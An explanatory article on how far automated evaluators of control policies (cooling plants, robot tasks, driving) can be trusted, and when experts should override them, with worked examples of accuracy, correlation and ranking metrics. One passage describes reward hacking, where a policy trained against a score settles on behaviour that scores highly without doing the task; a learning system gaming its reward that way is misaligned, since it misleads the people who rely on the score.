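# When experts should overrule automated evaluations of control policies

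## What is scored, who scores it, and what an override is

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to choose what to do next. A thermostat follows a simple one, heating when the room is below the target temperature and stopping when it is above. Larger policies run cooling plants, steer cars, close a robot's gripper or adjust the dose of a drug, and some are neural networks whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading them. Engineers therefore judge a policy by what it does. Increasingly, they leave that judging to an evaluator, an automated procedure that scores the policy's behaviour. Experts who know the plant or the patient look at the same behaviour and sometimes disagree with the score, and someone then has to decide whether to follow the expert or the evaluator.

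### A cooling plant as the example

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water from a central plant. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy for such plants that Google and DeepMind tried at two real sites. Every five minutes, the policy receives the state, about 50 numbers such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are on, and returns an action of 12 values. Some of these values switch equipment on or off. Others are setpoints, which are targets for the equipment to maintain, such as the temperature of the chilled water. The reward for each step is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

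One run of the policy from start to finish is a rollout, and the return G adds up its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, rₙ is the reward at the last, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the plant uses 40, 35 and 30 kilowatt-hours in three steps. The return is −105 with γ = 1 and −(40 + 31.5 + 24.3) = −95.8 with γ = 0.9. A cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Luo and colleagues left out the discount and averaged power use over a fixed look-ahead period, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

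The highest return this formula allows is zero, which is reached when the plant stays switched off. The building's owner also wants comfort and safe operation, so Luo and colleagues handled these outside the formula, with 24 separate limits on sensor readings. Other designers include comfort in the formula. For example, the reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) subtracts a penalty for every degree a room is below 20 °C or above 26 °C.

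A score that adds two different quantities needs a weight, and the weight can decide which controller wins. Suppose the lowest score wins, controller A uses 10 units of energy and causes 4 of discomfort, and controller B uses 12 and causes 1. If a unit of discomfort counts half as much as a unit of energy, A wins by 12 to 12.5. If they count equally, B wins by 13 to 14, though these are the same two controllers.

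The effect is large, at least in the one simulated house that Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues studied in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They heated it with three control algorithms, each at twelve weights, and with versions that treated the comfort band as a firm requirement. Energy use differed by at most 2% between the three algorithms at the largest weight, but by 7 to 33% depending on whether comfort was a weighted cost or a firm requirement. They also cite a review of 79 studies of learned building controllers, which found 68 reward structures whose designers had picked the weights by trial, so such scores contain a good deal of human judgement before any expert disagrees with them.

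### Kinds of evaluator

The simplest way to score a policy is to add up costs from sensor logs. Rule-based metrics are similar, and check or count something an engineer has specified in advance. *Evaluation methodology of Model Predictive Controllers for building's energy systems* (2025) lists several for buildings, including the percentage of energy saved, the share of time outside the comfort range and the cut in peak power. A rule can also return a margin instead of a yes or no. If a robot's gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table, closing at 0.1 metres gives a margin of +0.15 and closing at 0.3 metres gives −0.05.

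Rules need measurements, and a kitchen drawer, unlike a cooling plant, has no meters to supply them. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for such cases. They steered a robot by hand for under ten minutes to collect about 1,000 images of success and failure, then tuned a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in pictures and text) to answer questions like "Is the drawer open?" The system runs the policy, classifies the final image, uses a second policy to reset the scene, and repeats. It completes 500 rollouts a day, with about three requests for human help. Testing one well-known robot policy by hand had taken more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of labour.

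A more general model can judge video of tasks for which nobody has trained a special classifier. In *OSCAR* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 receives the instruction and 32 frames of a rollout and returns a success flag, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open model for the same job that costs about 19 cents in computing per 1,000 verdicts, excluding video handling. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 95.2% on a robot it had seen in training and 78.2% on footage from laboratories and robots outside its robot-specific training.

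Some automated evaluations replace the real-world trial as well as the human judge. They run the policy in a simulator, which computes what would happen from physics, or in a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict it, often as video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a world model. The policy proposes movements, the video model generates what the robot's four cameras would show next, and the policy acts on those images. This allows tests that would be unsafe on hardware, such as whether a robot will put a piece of plastic on a stove. When compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the world model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The video model generated the rollouts, but people still judged whether each one had succeeded.

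Sometimes nobody can run the new policy, even in simulation. A hospital, for example, may have only records of the treatments its doctors chose and what happened afterward. Off-policy evaluation uses such data to estimate how a different policy would have done.

### Cheap scores and credible ones

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 ways of judging robot policies and sorts them into four families by where the judgement comes from. It calls them all verifiers, including human judges. In the paper, a verifier's availability is how few resources a verdict requires, how early in a rollout it arrives and how often one can ask for it. Its credibility is how much one can infer about the task from a high score.

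| Family | Example | Availability | What credibility depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Raters compare two rollouts without knowing which policy made them | Low: every verdict takes a person's time | Closest to what the task is for, but raters can be subjective or inconsistent |
| Rule-based and formal | A check that the object ended up in the box | High once the measurements exist | Whether the rule and the measurements represent the task |
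| Learned and pretrained | A classifier or vision-language model scores images | High, often for every frame | Whether the model holds up outside its training data |
| Model-intrinsic | The policy's own uncertainty about its next action | Highest: the number already exists | Describes the model and only indirectly the task |

Wan and colleagues find that, across the four, credibility falls as availability rises. The last row shows why most clearly. A policy's confidence takes almost no effort to read, but it measures how familiar a situation is to the policy, so a failure that looks familiar can score well.

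The finding is a reading of the literature; nobody measured all 150 on a common scale, and rules fit it only loosely. An electricity meter, for example, is cheap, constant and highly credible about electricity. It misleads only someone who treats electricity as all that matters in a building. The top of the ordering is also partly an assumption because, as the survey notes, researchers seldom report the error rate of the people who supply the reference labels. World models have no row of their own because the rows are sorted by judge, and either a person or a vision-language model can score a generated video.

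### What hangs on a score

The most obvious decision is release, or whether a policy may run on the real system. For policies learned from old records, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends holding off deployment until more data exist if the records cover too little of what the new policy would do.

The question comes up again each time a policy is retrained after release. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop for robots and driving systems. A policy gathers experience, engineers or software retrain it on that experience, and a judge compares the new version with the old to decide which to keep. Across 56 published loops, they found that the judges included simulators, human raters, classifiers, learned critics and vision-language models. In one round of their own robot experiments, the classifier accepted 65 of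 the 196 rollouts that had failed. Such errors can affect later rounds, because the version that is kept collects the data for the next round.

Choosing between versions only requires scores that put them in the right order, whereas a release decision can also depend on the scores' actual values. The video world model predicted success rates that were too low for all the policies, which does not harm a ranking. But if the team had required, say, 70% predicted success before release, the same model could have rejected policies that succeed more than 70% of the time on the real robot.

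A score must be more reliable for retraining a policy than for ranking finished ones. Finished policies weren't trained to maximize the score, and scattered errors tend to average out. When the score is the training reward, training searches for whatever behavior scores highly, and Wan and colleagues observe that a single region of wrongly high scores can then make the score unusable. The policy settles in that region and earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. They also describe a use with even less room for error, which is deciding within milliseconds whether a robot may carry out an action. Wrongly approving an action can break the robot.

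### Overrides and interventions

An override is an authorised person's decision to act on an expert judgement instead of the evaluator's score. For example, a facility manager overrides an evaluation by keeping the old cooling controller although the new one scored better. An operator who notices the chilled water warming on a hot afternoon and immediately hands the plant back to the old controller is intervening in its operation, not overriding an evaluation. Luo and colleagues had the building's management system modified to make this switch safe.

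An override replaces the automated verdict on a policy, usually after many rollouts and with time to look at logs and ask a colleague. It differs from an intervention, in which a person acts at one moment of one rollout and may have only seconds to decide. Either can happen without the other. For example, a safety driver may grab the wheel once and still agree that the new version is better.

Robotics researchers mostly study interventions, which they classify by whether a person or the software initiates them. In HG-DAgger, one of the methods Wan and colleagues cover, a human driver watches and takes over in unsafe states, and the corrections become training examples. In ThriftyDAgger, the software requests help when the situation is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a limit on how often it may do so.

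Interventions can also go into a score, which is one way they get confused with overrides. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of a driving policy on a full-size electric van and scored each drive by the fraction of the route completed before the first intervention. A touch on the brake, steering or throttle ended the count, as did a stall or a timeout. The safety driver did not know which version was driving. The driver's interventions were an input to the score, and overruling the score afterwards would have been a separate decision.

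European law makes much the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight of high-risk systems, gives overseers the power to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output, and separately lists the power to intervene in its operation or stop it. The distinction is not identical, because "output" can mean a policy's proposed action as well as a score. These duties are not yet binding, since the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to the Ukrainian news report *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* from Економічна правда.

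A downward override rejects a policy with a passing score, and an upward override accepts one with a failing score. A mistaken downward override leaves the old policy running and loses the improvement the new one would have brought. A mistaken upward override puts a bad policy on the real plant.

Whether an expert will more often need to overturn a fail or a pass depends on how the evaluator errs. *OSCAR* tested GPT-5 on 100 clips of real robots, half labelled by people as successes and half as failures, and the model agreed with the label on 78. It recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes, so in 17 of the 22 disagreements it had failed a rollout that people called a success, and in 5 it had passed a failure. An expert reviewing those clips would mostly be changing fails to passes. With the classifier that passed a third of all failures, the dangerous mistakes are the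 passes that should have been fails.

### Two opening positions

The first reason to follow the score is consistency. The same formula applied to the same logs always gives the same number, and a sceptic can rerun the calculation. Chen published 20,628 individual predictions along with the model, so anyone can look for errors. By contrast, the human labels in one of his test sets came from a single person judging each of 200 videos. That person found 65 too ambiguous to call, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. Scoring is also easy to repeat hundreds of times, which matters when two policies differ by a few percentage points and one expert can watch perhaps a few dozen runs. Finally, scores can carry a stated risk of error, which an expert's impression does not. Huang and colleagues keep a new version only if a statistical test confirms the gain, with at most a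 5% chance, under the test's assumptions, of accepting one that is no better.

The case for the expert is that a formula includes only what someone could measure and wrote into it. The comfort penalty for rooms between 20 and 26 °C leaves out humidity and air movement because the test building had no sensors for them, but a person would notice that a 25 °C room felt clammy. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that check safety separately from success, the policies that complete more tasks are not the safer ones. They also cite work in which leading vision-language models classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success, though people judge such tasks easily.

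Adding the missing knowledge to the formula is the natural remedy, and it sometimes works. But Luo and colleagues, who wanted to penalize breaches of the cooling plant's limits and knew that small ones were acceptable, found it very hard to get anyone to give specific penalty values. They used predicted limits instead and adjusted them by hand when necessary.

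## Measuring how far an automated score can be trusted

Automated evaluators range from agreeing with people almost every time to doing little better than chance. To test one, engineers run some policies for real, score the same behaviour automatically and compare the results. They usually summarise the comparison as a single number, such as an accuracy or a correlation, and someone must then work out which decisions that number supports.

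### Pairing scores with real outcomes

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a protocol for testing world models, and most of it applies to any evaluator. They ran several versions of a policy on a real robot, and people recorded whether each rollout succeeded. They trained the world models on other episodes, so the test's object layouts and starting positions were new to the models. The policy then acted inside the world model from the first frame of each test episode, and annotators compared the generated outcome with the real one.

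Three annotators independently scored each generated rollout on a scale from 0 to 3 that combines outcome accuracy with video fidelity. A rollout scores 2 or 3 if its outcome matches the real one and 0 or 1 if it does not, with the higher score in each pair going to the more faithful video. An average of 2 can therefore mean that every outcome was right or that half were wrong, so anyone choosing between policies needs the share of correct outcomes as a separate figure.

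Ma and colleagues also removed rollouts whose outcome stayed unclear after human checking. This gives clean labels, but an evaluator in daily use will have to score unclear cases too, and it probably makes more mistakes on them. Their main finding was that reliability across seven models depended mostly on whether the generated robot kept following the policy's actions over a long rollout, and much less on how realistic the frames looked. This is a reason not to judge a world model by eye.

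### Errors on single rollouts

The simplest measure is the share of rollouts on which the automated verdict is correct. This share is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, gives the example of John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but his critics noticed that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado.

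Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving the two outcomes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (successes passed ÷ all successes + failures failed ÷ all failures)

Balanced accuracy is the average of an evaluator's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so an evaluator that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a robot-failure detector that almost always answers "failure". Its developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set of 960 failures and 244 successes, where always answering "failure" would score 79.7%. On a balanced set of 60 clips, it recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes, so its balanced accuracy was ½ × (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.53.

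Balanced accuracy also shows how much of a real difference between two policies survives the scoring. Suppose an evaluator passes a share *a* of successes and fails a share *b* of failures, and a policy really succeeds in a share *s* of its rollouts. The measured success rate is then

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b)

If the automated score has the same true positive rate and the same true negative rate for two policies, the gap between their measured success rates is the real gap multiplied by twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.77, a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.4. At 0.60, it shrinks to 2, and detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many rollouts as with perfect verdicts.

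Those two values come from FailBench, the widest test so far of vision-language models as judges of robots. Navasardyan and colleagues gathered 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real and 2 simulated, and kept the original teams' success labels. They checked about a quarter of the clips by hand and replaced those with wrong or ambiguous labels. Thirteen detectors then judged whether the robot had completed the task in each attempt.

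The best of them, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across sources, or about one wrong verdict in four. Its results on individual sources ranged from 0.60 to 0.90. The lowest was on contact-rich assembly, in which people steered a robot arm through jobs on a standard task board. No detector in the main comparison scored above 0.60 there. Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors do well when the outcome can be judged by which object moved, but poorly when it depends on whether two parts made contact. The evidence that a peg is fully seated may occupy a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

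Simple remedies helped a little. Cropping the picture to the region that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best detectors scored 0.78, at about three times the cost. The panel could also be improved. It includes some older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, and every detector used only images, although four of the sources had also recorded force or sound. It might be much easier to tell whether a peg is seated with a force sensor than with a camera.

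Navasardyan and colleagues also report that models tend to answer "success" when the evidence is unclear. This is the weakest of their findings, because it rests on an informal reading of one model's written reasoning (Google's Gemma-4-31B-it), and they acknowledge that it has no statistical support. The examples are still suggestive. In one, the reasoning raised but did not resolve whether a toy was in a drawer or just at its mouth, and the verdict was success. In another, the model described an apple inside a bowl that was actually empty.

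Other evaluators make the opposite error and reject good rollouts. Two of the purpose-built detectors labeled almost everything a failure, and GPT-5's mistakes in the *OSCAR* test were mostly good rollouts that it marked as failures. The direction of the errors therefore has to be measured for each evaluator.

### Two evaluators that matched people

*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates simulated rooms from written descriptions and uses an AI agent to judge whether a robot has completed its task in them. The researchers checked 300 of the agent's verdicts by hand, covering 100 scenes under three conditions: before the robot acted, after it ran a standard policy, and after it ran a deliberately degraded one. They agreed with 299 and disagreed only on a case where a piece of fruit had landed on the edge of a plate.

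The test was easier than this suggests, because the two policies succeeded in only 16% and 12% of scenes. If no task was complete at the start, an evaluator that always answered "not done" would have matched about 272 of the 300 labels. Even so, one error among roughly 28 successes leaves balanced accuracy at about 0.98, far above anything in FailBench. This is probably because the agent can read each object's exact position from the simulator, while FailBench's detectors had only pictures.

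However, a small trial can mislead even when its verdicts are accurate. Pfaff and colleagues take the 16% and 12% as evidence that their system can tell a better policy from a worse one, but the gap is only four scenes. Even if those were the only scenes where the policies differed, and the standard policy did better in all four, two equally good policies would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight.

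Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, automated both the trials and the scoring of policies for a surgical robot. They first ran six policies on four suturing tasks, with ten real trials for each combination. A world model then generated three videos from the starting image of each trial, and a classifier trained on 2,310 labelled clips judged whether each video showed success. Two people judged the same videos. The intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only when raters give identical scores, was 0.836 between the classifier and the people and 0.811 between the two people.

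The classifier was therefore about as good as a human rater at judging the videos, but the videos showed too many successes. In some, a needle snapped into a gripper that was not lined up with it. With human labels, the simulated success rates were on average 14.0 points higher than the real ones (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 19.9), and with the classifier's labels they were 15.3 points higher. When Zbinden and colleagues trained the world model without examples of failure, the gap grew to 32.5 points.

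An evaluator's simulator and judge therefore need separate tests. Checking the classifier against people watching the same generated videos could not have revealed the 14-point overestimate, because the people saw the same false successes. This bias affects release decisions in the opposite direction from that of the Veo world simulator, which predicted success rates that were too low. A surgical policy that really succeeds 60% of the time would appear to succeed about 74% of the time and would pass a 70% threshold. A modest number of expert labels can correct a steady bias like this, as a later section explains.

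### How a high correlation can go with a wrong choice

Teams that use an evaluator to choose between policies usually report how well its scores track real success rates. The most common measure is the Pearson correlation. If x is the real rate, y is the evaluator's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation coefficient r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Adding the same amount to every score leaves r unchanged, so r can't be used to detect whether all the scores are too high by the same amount.

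It can also miss the one thing a chooser needs, which is the order of the policies. Suppose two policies attempt an easy task and a hard one:

| | Easy task, real rate | Easy task, score | Hard task, real rate | Hard task, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Over the four pairs of numbers, r is 0.96. Yet the evaluator scores B higher on both tasks, although A is better on both. The correlation is high only because the scores separate the easy task from the hard one, which doesn't require an evaluator. When r is computed from each policy's average over the two tasks, it is −1.

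The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, looks only at the order. It comes from the developers of SIMPLER, a simulator that recreates real robot test scenes. For each policy i, take all the policies j that the evaluator puts in the wrong order relative to i, and find the largest real gap among them. MMRV is the average of these gaps over the K policies, and also over the tasks if there are several:

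MMRV = (1/K) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ|

Here p is the real success rate, and a policy that is not out of order with any other contributes zero. An MMRV of 0 means no two policies with different real rates are out of order. In the table, each policy is out of order with one whose real rate differs by 0.1, so the MMRV is 0.1.

Viola measures the possible loss from trusting such numbers as regret, which is the real success rate of the best policy minus that of the policy the evaluator ranks first. For a reported r or MMRV, it calculates the largest regret that any evaluator with that value could cause when picking one of K policies on each task.

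The bound from r comes from a short argument. For the evaluator to prefer a policy that is worse by g, its scores must at least bring that policy level with the best one. The smallest error that does this moves each of them by g/2, which costs 2 × (g/2)² = g²/2 in squared error, or Tg²/2 over T tasks. A correlation of r leaves only a share 1 − r² of the variation in real rates unexplained. Since rates lie between 0 and 1, the squared deviations of K × T of them from their average add up to at most KT/4. So Tg²/2 cannot exceed KT(1 − r²)/4, and

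regret ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2)

The bound from MMRV is simpler. When the evaluator picks the wrong policy, the best policy is out of order with the one picked, so its term in the average is at least as large as the loss. The average has K terms, which gives

regret ≤ K × MMRV

and half of that if the evaluator never has a tie for first place. In the two-policy table, r = 0.96 allows a loss of up to 28 points. The MMRV allows 10, which is exactly what choosing B costs.

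A correlation gives a weak guarantee because the bound on the loss scales with the square root of the unexplained share, 1 − r², so halving that share lowers the bound by only about 30%. The bound also loosens as the number of candidates grows, and with fifteen or more policies a correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a loss of any size. Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation, and none is high enough to guarantee that the chosen policy is within five points of the best. The highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points. MMRV does better, but it gives the five-point guarantee in only 7 of the 48 cases where it was reported.

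Scores from real evaluators can also lead to bad choices. One set of SIMPLER's scores, averaged over changes in the scene's appearance, has a correlation of 0.834 with the real results of six policies on four tasks. Yet picking the top-scored policy for each task would have lost 19.7 points on average, compared with 9.7 for ignoring the task-by-task scores and using the best overall policy on every task.

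When MMRV compares policies only within each task, an evaluator can score a perfect 0 and still choose the wrong single policy to use on all tasks, because that choice also depends on how large the differences between policies are. On the published results for WorldGym, another world model, a perfect MMRV would allow a loss of 52 points in that choice. Given the table of real results, the correlation of 0.785 rules out any such loss.

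Correlation also gives some indication of which evaluator is better. Across 32 sets of machine-translation results, evaluators with higher correlations tended to cause smaller losses, although MMRV tracked the losses more closely in 27 of the sets. In a test on neural-network designs, correlation tracked losses more closely than MMRV did.

### A worked example

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the closest agreement between a robot evaluator and real results. Its world model, HF-WM, learned partly from videos of human hands, and extra training on altered actions taught it to generate failures as well as successes. The test used six policies from RoboArena, a project in which laboratories compare policies on real robots, with 90 sessions for each policy. HF-WM generated a video of every attempt, and GPT-5 judged whether the attempt had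 succeeded. The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average, with r = 0.983 and MMRV = 0.002.

Before using either bound, one has to know which numbers went into r. Tu and colleagues computed it from six pairs, each policy's real and predicted success rate over its 90 sessions. The easy-and-hard-task effect therefore cannot inflate it, and the bounds apply to choosing one of the six policies for the whole set of sessions. With K = 6, they are

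from r: √(6 × (1 − 0.983²)/2) = √0.101 ≈ 0.32, or 32 points

from MMRV: 6 × 0.002 = 0.012, or about 1 point

Both numbers describe the same evaluator and the same six policies. The MMRV is just above zero because HF-WM predicted a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90, or 1.1 points. On these data, choosing a policy by HF-WM would have lost at most that one success, but the correlation alone does not rule out a loss of 32 points.

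Both bounds are worst-case limits, not predictions of the likely regret. The 32 points are an upper limit across all possible evaluators with r = 0.983, including unrealistic ones. When Viola added random errors to nine published tables, the bound from the correlation was 31 to 180 times the average regret, and the ratio grew as the errors shrank. The bound from MMRV was about 5 to 6 times the regret.

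The 1-point bound also assumes that the measured success rates are exact. With 90 sessions, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. All six policies attempted the same sessions, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise, but the true order of two policies a point apart remains unknown.

The test may also have been easier than evaluating a new policy. HF-WM received the first image of each session and the policy's whole sequence of actions, presumably taken from the real run. A policy that has never run on the robot would have to choose each action from the generated images, as in the protocol of Ma and colleagues. Errors in those images could then cause it to choose the wrong actions.

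For comparison, the automated surgical evaluation had an average MMRV of 0.096 over its six policies. The same calculation gives 58 points, so that figure alone is not a very reliable basis for picking a policy for each suturing task.

### What to ask of an evaluator

An expert deciding whether to overrule an automated evaluator needs to know separately how often it passes failures and how often it fails successes. If an evaluator correctly judges about 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 rollouts, the evaluator will fail about 21 of the successes and 8 of the failures. Nearly three quarters of its "fail" verdicts are then wrong, so an expert who overturned them all would usually be right. For a policy that succeeds in only 10 of 100 rollouts, most of the same evaluator's "pass" verdicts would be wrong.

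Both rates should come with confidence intervals, which are often wide. FailBench has 124 assembly attempts, so a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on them is uncertain by up to about 9 points either way. The *AutoEval* robot station chose the best policy on every task in its published results, but Viola calculates that with 50 trials per policy and task, those results guarantee only that a choice is within 30 points of the best. Guaranteeing a choice within five points would take about a thousand trials per policy and task.

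Vision-language models' answers also vary with how the models are run. Of 30 clips that all show failures, Gemini 3 Flash caught 12 in FailBench's main comparison and 17 in a later run with settings chosen to reduce randomness. Anyone who relies on such a model should fix its version, prompt and settings before measuring its error rates, and measure them again after any change.

The evaluator's test data should also resemble the data it will judge. In FailBench, Guardian, a detector built for robot failures, scored 0.85 and 0.74 on two datasets from its developers. On the other eleven sources that contain both successes and failures, it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general-purpose model it was built from. All five specialised detectors did worse on average than the models they were built from, although the difference was negligible for two.

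Evaluators that rank policies have a similar problem with new tasks. According to Viola, an evaluator would need 120 published tasks, drawn at random, before a five-point guarantee extended to new tasks with 95% confidence, even if it made no mistakes on the published ones. The robot studies that publish full results have at most 17 tasks. None of these figures covers policies trained against the evaluator's own score. Such training can make the evaluator much less reliable, as the next section describes.

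Viola recommends that developers publish the full tables of real results and scores, with the number of trials for each entry, and state which decision the evaluator is meant to support. If they publish less, a team can run a small test on its own footage. About 70 successes and 70 failures, labelled by people who have not seen the evaluator's verdicts, are enough to estimate error rates like those in FailBench to within roughly 10 percentage points.

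## Finding what the cost function omits or gets wrong

Running more rollouts reduces sampling error, but it cannot add a term that the cost function lacks, such as one for humidity. Designers have trouble preventing such gaps because even the people who run the equipment find it surprisingly hard to list everything that matters in advance.

### Rules that experts know but have not listed

In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule, but listing all the rules in advance was very difficult. Judging one situation takes only the knowledge it brings to mind, while a complete list has to cover every state the plant could reach, including states the old controller never produced. The managers had also never needed to state their rules precisely enough for a computer.

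After many discussions, the list held 59 limits on actions as well as the 24 on sensor readings. Some were complicated. One limit on a temperature t₁ had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)(o₁ − l₂)/(h₂ − l₂))))

where the other symbols are a mixture of measurements and values that the manager had set, which could change over time.

The finished list was still wrong in places, usually because it was too strict. Sometimes the learned policy produced no action at all because conflicting limits ruled out every option. At other times, the plant's existing rule-based controller took an action that the learned policy would also have chosen if its limits had allowed it. Some limits on sensor readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues worked through these cases with Trane, which provided the building management system, and relaxed the limits.

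Before those corrections, a count of violations would have been a poor reason to reject a policy. An expert who had seen the trusted old controller break the same limit without harming the building would have had good grounds to override the evaluation upward.

Language models can now write such rules as code, but someone still has to check the rules against the task. Eureka, which Wan and colleagues survey, has a model propose reward functions, trains a policy on each, and keeps the ones whose policies do best on a separate measure of the task. Its rewards beat human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. Code-as-Monitor, which generates checks for a running robot, tests only that the generated code runs. Eureka's approach is safer, but the separate measure it depends on may also have gaps.

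### Turning expert knowledge into tests

Experts who cannot list every rule can often say how the equipment should respond to a change. Luo and colleagues used this knowledge to test a neural network that predicts energy use and sensor readings. Their policy uses these predictions to compare up to 100,000 possible actions at each step. The standard test of the network is its mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and measurement. Early versions did well on this test but often ignored the actions completely, so their predictions could not show which actions were better. They had been trained on the old controller's records, in which many settings hardly ever changed, so weather and cooling load were enough to predict energy use.

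Each new test changes a single action at one recorded moment and compares the predicted effect with the one experts expect. For example, engineers knew that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. The plant's records confirmed this. Two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of cooling), but less at 800 tons.

Luo and colleagues collected a few dozen such relationships and combined them into one number, for which lower is better:

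test score = average over relationships of (average of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ scale)

The scale makes errors in different units comparable. The team relied mainly on the new automated test's score to decide whether to deploy a new version of the network, and accepted a larger squared error in return for a better test score. Experts had decided once to replace the standard score with this test, so nobody had to argue the point again for every version.

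The live trials then tested whether the policy saved energy at two sites, a university and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned policy and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues dropped the two hours after every handover and grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load. They compared the controllers within each group and weighted each difference by the time spent in that group. The learned policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the limits about as often as the old controller.

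Both trials took place between the cool and warm seasons. The savings were smaller at high temperatures and heavy loads, so they might be lower in a hot summer. But engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so an ordinary plant might save more. The trial design removes most of the effect of weather and load from the energy figure, but it cannot show whether the 24 limits described comfort correctly.

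### How a driving score can punish good driving

The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS, shows how a carefully designed formula can still prefer the worse behaviour. It comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic, and it scores the path that a driving policy plans for the next four seconds:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) ÷ 16

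All the terms lie between 0 and 1. The first four cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and disobeying traffic lights. A zero on any of these four makes the whole score zero. The weighted average covers progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC).

Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, look closely at two of these terms. Lane keeping is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, and 1 otherwise. Progress compares the distance the car covers, d, with the distance that a reference planner would cover:

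EP = min(1, d ÷ d_ref)

The formula omits this ratio when d_ref is below 5 metres. Neither term accounts for why the car left its lane or slowed down.

Suppose a van has stopped at the edge of the lane and the reference planner would cover 20 metres. Car A moves out around the van and spends more than two seconds off-centre. Car B stays in its lane behind the van. Both score perfectly on everything else.

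| | Distance | EP | LK | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A, moves around the van | 19 m | 0.95 | 0 | 13.75 ÷ 16 = 0.86 |
| Car B, hangs back | 14 m | 0.70 | 1 | 14.5 ÷ 16 = 0.91 |

Car B wins, although most drivers would probably do what car A did. This is because lane keeping has a weight of 2 and progress has a weight of 5, so leaving the lane carries the same penalty as losing 2/5 of the reference distance, which is 8 metres here. Car B would have won with any distance over 11 metres.

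*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy in the official score, which does not penalize a policy for breaking a rule that the human driver in the recording also broke. If that driver went around the van, car A's lane-keeping penalty disappears and its score rises to 0.98. But if the driver waited, the penalty stays, even if going around would have been just as good.

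### Checking the score against a person's preferences

Song and colleagues first scored the trained human drivers in the recordings, who earned 0.92 on one part of the data and 0.90 on the other. The drivers did almost perfectly on collisions and traffic lights but lost marks on lane keeping and progress. Those lost marks alone do not prove that the formula is wrong, because even good drivers sometimes drift in their lane or drive too slowly. But when the team looked at the low-scoring scenes, they often found drivers making room for something or slowing down for a good reason.

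The human lane-keeping scores averaged 0.90 and 0.87. They should have been 1 with the official remedy, so Song and colleagues seem to have used the formula without it. The official version would probably have done better in their tests, at least where the human driver had left the lane.

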